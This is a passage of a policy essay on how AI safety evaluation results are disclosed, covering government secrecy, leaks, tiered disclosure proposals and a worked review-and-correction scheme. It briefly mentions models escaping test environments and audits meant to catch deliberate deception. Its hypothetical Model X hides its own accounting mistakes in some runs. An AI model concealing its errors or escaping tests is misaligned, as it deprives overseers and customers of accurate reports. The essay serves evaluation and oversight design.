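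Publishing evidence limits the damage done when experts depend on an AI company's goodwill. If an evaluator plays down a worrying result but includes the numbers, a statistician with no ties to the company can object. Probably nobody will object if only vetted experts see the numbers and all of them need that company's goodwill.

### Who gets vetted

The insiders may also be the wrong group. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, cites a Semafor report that the White House generally left smaller and open-source AI companies out of discussions of its AI review framework. On 9 September, 28 organisations from the left and right, including Americans for Prosperity and the Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), they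 accepted that some parts may need to stay secret, but warned that showing the rules only to the largest companies could help those companies shape regulation in their own favour and entrench their models.

The way the government chose its trusted partners raises a similar concern. It told Protect Democracy that the partners came from confidential customer lists submitted to the national cyber director's office. If so, an organisation's chance of early access may depend on whether it already buys from a leading AI company. A hospital or volunteer software project that isn't on any list might need the warning just as badly. Access to good deepfake detectors is similarly uneven.

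The administration could reply that every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the framework covers only models whose developers keep their code private, so open-source companies had less need to see it. These reasons explain why the group was small but not why its membership is secret. Xen's developers publish the name of every organisation that gets their early warnings and let rejected applicants appeal. A list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model would be more useful to a thief than Xen's list, but the government could publish its selection criteria without naming anyone.

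### Decisions that outsiders can't contest

Hickok points out that smaller AI companies, academics and journalists can't find out what the government's threshold for a "covered" model is, how officials set it, or whether they apply it consistently. When the US government judges the safety of drugs or cars, it publishes some of its criteria, and courts and independent experts can examine the records.

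Uncertainty makes this secrecy more harmful. Suppose a model crosses the threshold if it can solve half of a certain kind of hacking task, and it solves 55 of 100 in the test. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 65%, so its true success rate could be above or below half. Someone who saw only the label "covered", and not the score, wouldn't know that the decision had been close and that more tests might be worth asking for.

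A Commerce Department order of 12 June 2026 shows how much can depend on judgments that outsiders can't examine. By Protect Democracy's account, the order led Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. The department used an export-control power in a way no one had before. The government first restored Mythos 5 only to trusted partners, without naming them or explaining how it had chosen them, and lifted the controls on 30 June. The customers who lost access had no public evidence to support an argument that the order was unnecessary, or that it should have lasted longer.

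This order was separate from the voluntary framework, under which a developer can decline to take part and officials may share an assessment with the company concerned. Outsiders can also sue. Protect Democracy's lawsuit has already produced 132 pages and a list of what the government is withholding, and a judge can inspect secret records in private. But such a lawsuit can only force the government to release documents, not correct a mistaken test result, and Protect Democracy argues that several more models will have come out before the case ends.

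Secrecy also affects people trying to fix the problems. After the Hugging Face attack, AI companies and independent evaluators began working on ways to stop models from escaping their test environments. Protect Democracy notes that these groups can't tell whether the government's review already tests for such escapes or whether their new safeguards conflict with its requirements.

*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) calls for safety benchmarks that are public and easy to interpret. Taylor set up the US testing centre and now runs an AI company. Fully public benchmarks would make decisions easier to contest, but developers could train their models on the questions, which is why METR keeps most of its tasks private.

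### Leaks

The public may still hear about a restricted result. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported on staff fears about unreleased AI models. Outsiders can't test unreleased models, so readers can't easily tell whether such fears come from one strange transcript or from thousands of runs.

Disclosing part of a result can also be worse than disclosing all or none of it, as happened with the early heart data on the weight-loss drug Contrave. If a company's AI results leak, it can either publish the rest of the evidence, which may not be ready, or ask the public to trust it. Publishing the numbers then is less convincing, because readers will wonder whether the company would have published them without the leak.

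Defenders of secrecy can fairly answer that a leak usually reveals much less than full publication would. Nobody learns how to attack a power grid from a story about frightened employees. Leaks are also sometimes the only check on a gatekeeper. The public learned that CAISI's reports had been halted, and that the centre had new ties to the White House, only because people with inside knowledge talked to journalists. But an organisation that relies on leaks to correct its mistakes can't control when they happen or how accurate they are.

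### Covid data withheld for fear of misreading

The US officials who restricted AI results cited security and confidentiality, so we have to look outside AI to see what happens when a government withholds data because people might misread them. On 20 February 2022 the *New York Times* reported that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, had spent more than a year collecting data on Covid-19 hospital patients by age, race and vaccination status, but had not published most of the data.

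A CDC spokeswoman, Kristen Nordlund, gave several reasons. Some of the data were "not yet ready for prime time". The hospital figures covered only about 10% of the US population. And the agency feared people would misinterpret them as showing that vaccines didn't work.

That fear was reasonable. Suppose a region has a million adults, and 90% of them have had a vaccine that cuts the risk of a hospital stay by 80%.

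| | Adults | Hospital stays per 100,000 | Hospital patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 900,000 | 20 | 180 |
| Unvaccinated | 100,000 | 100 | 100 |

About 64% of the patients are vaccinated, even though the vaccine works very well. Someone who hears only the 64% might conclude that the vaccine is useless or even harmful. That person ignores the base rate, as does a teacher who trusts every flag from an AI detector. In the same month, Scottish officials announced that they would stop publishing Covid hospital admissions and deaths by vaccination status because anti-vaccine campaigners were misrepresenting the figures.

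But the third column of the table shows the danger to each group correctly, and the CDC could have led with rates like these. The CDC's point about the 10% sample was also weak, because the agency had tracked flu for years with samples of about that size. Even a small share of the population can give a precise estimate if the sample contains enough people.

The secrecy kept the data from specialists as well as the public. Outside scientists advising on booster shots had to rely heavily on figures from Israel. Jessica Malaty Rivera, an epidemiologist who had helped run the volunteer Covid Tracking Project, told the *Times* that researchers had been begging for such detailed data for two years. She thought people were more likely to misinterpret the pandemic without data than when scientists published data with proper explanations and caveats.

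The CDC's choices also made people suspicious of its motives. When it published its first major data on how well boosters worked in adults under 65, it left out people aged 18 to 49, the group least likely to benefit. The agency was recommending boosters for them at the time. It may have sincerely worried about confusing people, but the data it left out would also have been the most useful to its critics.

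Nobody can know how people would have reacted to the full data. Some people would certainly have misused the data, as some did in Scotland. But withholding the data didn't stop people from claiming that the vaccines had failed, and it left independent experts with less American evidence to use in reply.

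## How could a tiered disclosure scheme be designed?

Gatekeepers have less room to favour themselves when someone else writes the rules before a result arrives. Four proposals from 2026 include such rules. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want independent auditors to see a company's private evidence and publish their conclusions. Vishwarupe and colleagues would limit what researchers can claim from evidence that nobody else can check. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a ladder of disclosure levels, with a named committee responsible for each restriction. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, discuss evaluators who work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees.

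| Proposal | What it covers | What the public gets if some evidence stays secret | What happens in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Audits of AI companies | A summary of the audit's scope, depth and conclusions | Arbitration, or later a standards body |
| Vishwarupe and colleagues | Papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference | A summary and a reviewers' statement, or a weaker claim | The conference's appeals process |
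| Navaie | AI safety research | A log entry with the type of material withheld, a review date and the committee's names | A second committee with at least half new members |
| Charnock and colleagues | Evaluators inside AI companies | A detailed report with narrow redactions, at least every three months | The evaluator can publish the disagreement |

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that tiers also had support at a workshop on modelling AI risk. Participants wanted to share general insights widely and keep detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. They thought outsiders would often learn more from a risk model's structure than from its numbers. That may be true of a speculative account of how a catastrophe could unfold, but a test result is of little use without its numbers.

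### Weaker claims for evidence that outsiders can't check

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that AI safety suffers from an "evidential inversion", in which the most consequential claims are the least reproducible. Researchers who report a score on a standard image-recognition test normally publish the code, the model and the test images, so anyone can repeat the work. Governments depend much more on claims about whether a model gives dangerous help with biological weapons, but a developer that says testers found no such help may publish only a few paragraphs, without the test procedure or the reason for its danger threshold.

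The researchers based this ranking on their own judgment, drawing on transparency scores and examples. Hazard also explains part of the pattern, because nobody can safely publish a full test of weapons knowledge. Navaie's pilot study gives the argument some numerical support. None of the ten AI alignment papers he examined cited an independent replication, audit or outside red-team test of its main claim. But the sample is small, and the confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs from 0% to 28%.

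Vishwarupe and colleagues would make authors pay for secrecy by weakening their claims.

| Who can check the evidence | What the authors publish | What they may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Prompts, code, scoring rules and model version | Whatever the results support |
| A confidential panel | A summary of methods and results, the reason for secrecy, and the reviewers' statement | A strong but qualified conclusion |
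| Nobody outside | The claim, and why even a panel can't see the evidence | Background information only, and never that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release |

An invented paper illustrates the middle tier. Its authors say that a model stayed below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts about weapons. The panel finds the claim adequately supported but publishes three caveats. The AI model that scored the answers disagreed with human judges on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, the authors didn't give the tested model agent tools, and they didn't check whether it recognised that it was being tested.

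For a rare behaviour, the scoring caveat could determine whether a result is evidence of misbehaviour at all. If an automated judge wrongly marked 3% of harmless answers as harmful, a model that never misbehaved would seem to do so in about 3 of 100 runs. A reader who knew the judge's error rate could see this without reading the secret prompts.

The tiers depend on who can check the evidence, not on how much there is. A public test with 20 prompts would qualify for the top tier, although a checklist would tell reviewers to flag any safety figure that lacked a confidence interval or other measure of uncertainty. The same rules apply to warnings and reassurances, so a researcher with secret evidence that a model had crossed a danger threshold couldn't make that claim the core of a paper. Limiting unsupported reassurances makes sense, but an unconfirmed warning can be useful if it prompts officials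 to ask for the evidence.

Developers could avoid the rules by publishing on their own websites. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review. That may be true of their scientific papers, but Anthropic's risk reports have influenced debate without peer review. The rules would have more effect if companies applied the same limits to their own reports.

### Who approves a restriction

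Navaie's ladder has four levels: full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. In a delayed release, researchers announce the restriction immediately and publish the material once the risk has fallen. Full publication includes a summary of the study's "uncertainty register", which lists its assumptions, known gaps and possible failures.

Each restriction needs approval from a committee that includes at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside specialist. The committee records who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction or limited access would reduce it, which level of the ladder applies, and when to reconsider. A missing answer is a reason to refuse the restriction. A gatekeeper who feared only that a result was wrong, or that people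 would misread it, would therefore struggle to get approval. So would one protecting a trade secret, even though Navaie intends the ladder to protect trade secrets too.

The committee's members sign a public log entry, and anyone can challenge the restriction or its extension past the review date. But the lead researcher helps judge a restriction on their own work, and at a company the internal safety team can sometimes replace the outside specialist.

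Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a more independent panel of five to seven members, mostly academics and staff of government AI institutes. Members would step aside if they had written a paper with the authors under review in the past five years or received money from those authors' organisation in the past two. They would examine secret material in a secure environment that logs every access, because the researchers accept that leaks are a real risk. Reviewing five papers would take 200 to 300 hours, which is too long to spend on every odd result from 100 runs. A single reviewer could handle material that isn't hazardous.

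Navaie also suggests choosing some important claims by lottery for independent testing, so that a developer can't steer testers towards its best work. If each claim had a one-in-five chance of selection, a developer that published ten exaggerated claims would have an 89% chance of having at least one of them tested.

### What auditors and evaluators publish

Brundage and colleagues want three versions of each audit report. The company's board, relevant executives and some regulators would get the full report, while other staff and relevant government bodies would get a lightly redacted version. The company could publish a summary for everyone else, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. That statement is an important safeguard against what happened in L'Aquila, where residents heard a summary of the earthquake risk that the scientists hadn't approved.

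Each report would also state one of four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors would spend a few weeks testing a model and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second level, they would spend months examining records, repeating some of the company's tests and interviewing staff. The top two levels would involve continuous work designed to catch deliberate deception, and weren't yet feasible when the proposal came out in January.

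Readers need both the level of assurance and the uncertainty range around each result, because the level of assurance describes how thoroughly the auditors looked, not how likely a particular finding is to be true. Auditors may be able to prove within three weeks that someone switched off a safeguard, but they may not be able to measure a very rare behaviour even in a year.

Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors list the conditions behind a conclusion, such as the model version and safety settings, and that the conclusion lapse automatically when an important condition changes.

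Charnock and colleagues compare four amounts of public reporting.

| What the public gets | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Companies may be more willing to take part | Nobody outside can judge the work |
| A statement that an assessment took place | The assessment isn't secret | Readers may mistake participation for a good result |
| A summary | Readers learn the main findings and limitations | Near-misses may disappear because nobody was hurt |
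| A detailed report with evidence and reasoning | Readers can tell firm conclusions from tentative ones | It takes longer to prepare and contains more sensitive material |

One group of researchers recommends detailed reports, which suit low-confidence findings best. The company would publish a response saying which recommendations it will adopt. Serious concerns would go to a senior employee responsible for safety, and then to the board if that person didn't resolve them. The researchers also discuss an exit clause, under which a company could block the findings and disclose only the assessment's purpose and dates. This might attract more companies, but it would let them publish only the findings they liked.

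Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a related design in which evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly. When the evidence is weak, they would often need a third answer, that the data can't settle the question.

### What a company may redact

Under Charnock and colleagues' rules, a company sees the report before publication, points out factual errors and asks for redactions. The evaluator keeps control of the text and tells readers whether any redaction affects the conclusions. The researchers favour narrow grounds for redaction, like those proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A company could remove information that was sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to someone else, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

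The investigation of the Hugging Face attack used a notice of this kind. Redwood Research explains that a statement at the top of the report would tell readers if the investigators thought something important was missing and couldn't agree with OpenAI on how to describe it. The statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says that, apart from redactions noted in the text, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". A reader who trusts the investigators knows that the hidden material wouldn't reverse their findings.

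A company that can't veto a report can still redact it heavily. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access and said METR would publish its results (*An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company couldn't veto the six evaluators' conclusions. The next month, the company still redacted much of METR's evidence on how fast Anthropic's research was moving, for commercial reasons that the narrow limits would probably have allowed.

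A stricter rule could list facts that a company may never redact, such as the number of runs, the number of bad outcomes and the range. These facts seldom help an attacker. The list would work better for results about misbehaviour than for results about the speed of a company's research, because the measured speed may itself be secret.

Evaluators and companies are still working out such terms. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to avoid significant commercial ties to the companies they assess, which may be difficult with investments this large.

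### A simple decision rule

The four proposals set procedures but don't give a formula for weighing doubt against benefit. The following rule is only an illustration. A gatekeeper releases a finding to an audience if

$$p \times B > (1-p) \times H + M$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the finding is true, $B$ is the benefit of that audience knowing a true finding, $H$ is the harm of a false alarm, and $M$ is the expected harm from misuse.

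Suppose a finding has a 10% chance of being true, with $B = 100$ and $H = 5$. The expected benefit is 10, and the expected harm from a false alarm is 4.5. If $M$ is 2, the total expected harm is 6.5, so the gatekeeper releases the finding even though it's probably false. If $M$ is 6, the total is 10.5, and the gatekeeper withholds it. If more testing then raised $p$ to 20%, the benefit would be 20 and the harm 10, so the gatekeeper would release it.

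The values differ between audiences. For a group of 20 vetted experts, $B$ might be 60, $H$ might be 1 and $M$ might be 0.5. The expected benefit is then 6 and the expected harm 1.4, which favours telling them. But one of them might leak the finding. If $q$ is the chance of a leak and $K$ is its cost, the rule becomes

$$p \times B > (1-p) \times H + M + q \times K$$

If each of the 20 experts independently has a 1% chance of leaking the finding, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. Suppose a leak would cause a harm of 30, because the public would hear the claim without its limits and learn that someone had hidden it. This adds about 5.5 to the expected harm, for a total of 6.9, and the gatekeeper should no longer tell all 20. With five experts, the chance of a leak is about 5% and the total expected harm is 2.9. Telling five would therefore be worthwhile if they could provide most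 of the same benefit.

Nobody can measure most of these quantities, and a biased gatekeeper could choose convenient values. In the example where $M$ is 2, raising $H$ from 5 to 9 reverses the decision. The gatekeeper should therefore publish the estimates where possible, or at least show them to someone who can challenge them.

The rule also adds up benefits and harms regardless of who receives them. A false alarm may hurt a developer's sales, while a true warning benefits the developer's customers. Some people would say that customers have a right to the warning even if the total harm exceeds the total benefit. The rule also treats $H$ as fixed, although giving a clear range and a sensible precaution could reduce it. Finally, applying the rule to each finding separately can't reveal a gatekeeper who releases reassuring results and withholds alarming ones year after year.

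### One finding from first report to correction

Suppose a small testing group gives Model X, a product already on sale, an exercise in keeping a company's accounts. In 3 of 100 runs, the model hides a mistake it made. The group reports this to a panel of five named people, including at least one statistician, who have no ties to the group or the developer. Appeals go to a second panel, where at least half the members are new.

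| Step | Day | Who decides | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check by a second team | 1 to 21 | The panel draws a qualified team by lot and sets the number of runs | The testers or the developer, if the team has a conflict of interest |
| Public notice | 22 | The panel, if the second team also sees the behaviour | The developer, over the wording; the testers, over a refusal |
| Deadline | 60 | The scheme's rules, though the panel can add 30 days once | The testers or any customer, against an extension |
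| Public summary | 60 | The testers write it, and the panel rules on redactions | The testers or the developer |
| Correction | Any time after day 60 | The testers, or the panel if they refuse | Anyone |

For the second check, the panel asks for 1,000 new runs, and the second team sees the behaviour in 14 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.8% to 2.3%. The team leaves out the first 100 runs because the testers reported the behaviour only after happening to see it, so including them would tend to exaggerate the rate.

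The developer could obstruct this step by delaying access until the deadline or by retiring the version that misbehaved. The rules therefore require the developer to preserve that version, and the deadline stays the same even if the developer doesn't cooperate. If the second team hadn't seen the behavior in 1,000 runs, the panel wouldn't have issued a notice. But it would have counted the report in its annual total of unconfirmed findings, so that outsiders could see how often first reports aren't confirmed.

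**The notice** contains no details, like Project Zero's early notices. It says that the panel is reviewing how Model X reports its own mistakes and that the issue isn't a security flaw, and it gives the date when a summary will follow. A rival company might submit flimsy reports to trigger many notices about Model X, but most of those reports would fail the second check. The developer might press for wording so vague that customers would ignore it, but the testers could object.

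The publication deadline is set by rules written before anyone knows the result, like the stopping rules that trial monitoring committees follow. A developer could try to avoid the deadline by claiming on day 59 that publication would be dangerous. The panel therefore accepts such claims only until day 40, unless new evidence appears, and requires written answers like those on Navaie's form. If a developer released a new version and called the finding obsolete, the panel would still publish and name the version that the second team tested.

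**The summary.** The testers use natural frequencies and suggest a precaution:

> In 1,000 runs of a bookkeeping exercise, Model X hid its own mistake 14 times. Over many more runs, the rate would probably be between 8 and 23 in 1,000. The testers invented the company and its accounts, and the model may have recognised the test, so the rate in real offices could be higher or lower. If Model X is used for accounts, a person should check its corrections.

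The testers publish the scoring rules and the result of every run, but keep some exercises private so that developers can't train on them. Their evidence supports the claim that Model X sometimes hides mistakes in this exercise, but not a claim about how often it does so in real work.

The developer might try to manipulate the summary by disputing what counts as hiding a mistake. If it says that four of the 14 cases were only badly formatted reports, the panel can print both counts. The developer might also demand so many caveats that readers would miss the result, so the rules give it a separate 200-word reply instead.

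**The correction.** Four months later, a customer studying the published runs finds that the scoring program missed a file. The model had reported its mistake in that file in five of the 14 cases. The corrected count is 9 in 1,000, with a range of about 4 to 17. The panel puts the new figures at the top of the summary, leaves the old ones visible and sends the correction to everyone who received the original.

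The testers might have preferred to edit the page quietly, but the panel had published a hash of the first version, which would reveal any change. The correction states that nine cases remain, because the developer might otherwise advertise it as proof that the finding was false. When Model X's successor comes out, the panel marks the summary "not tested on the current version". It uses the word "fixed" only if another team repeats the exercise with enough runs to show that the rate has fallen.
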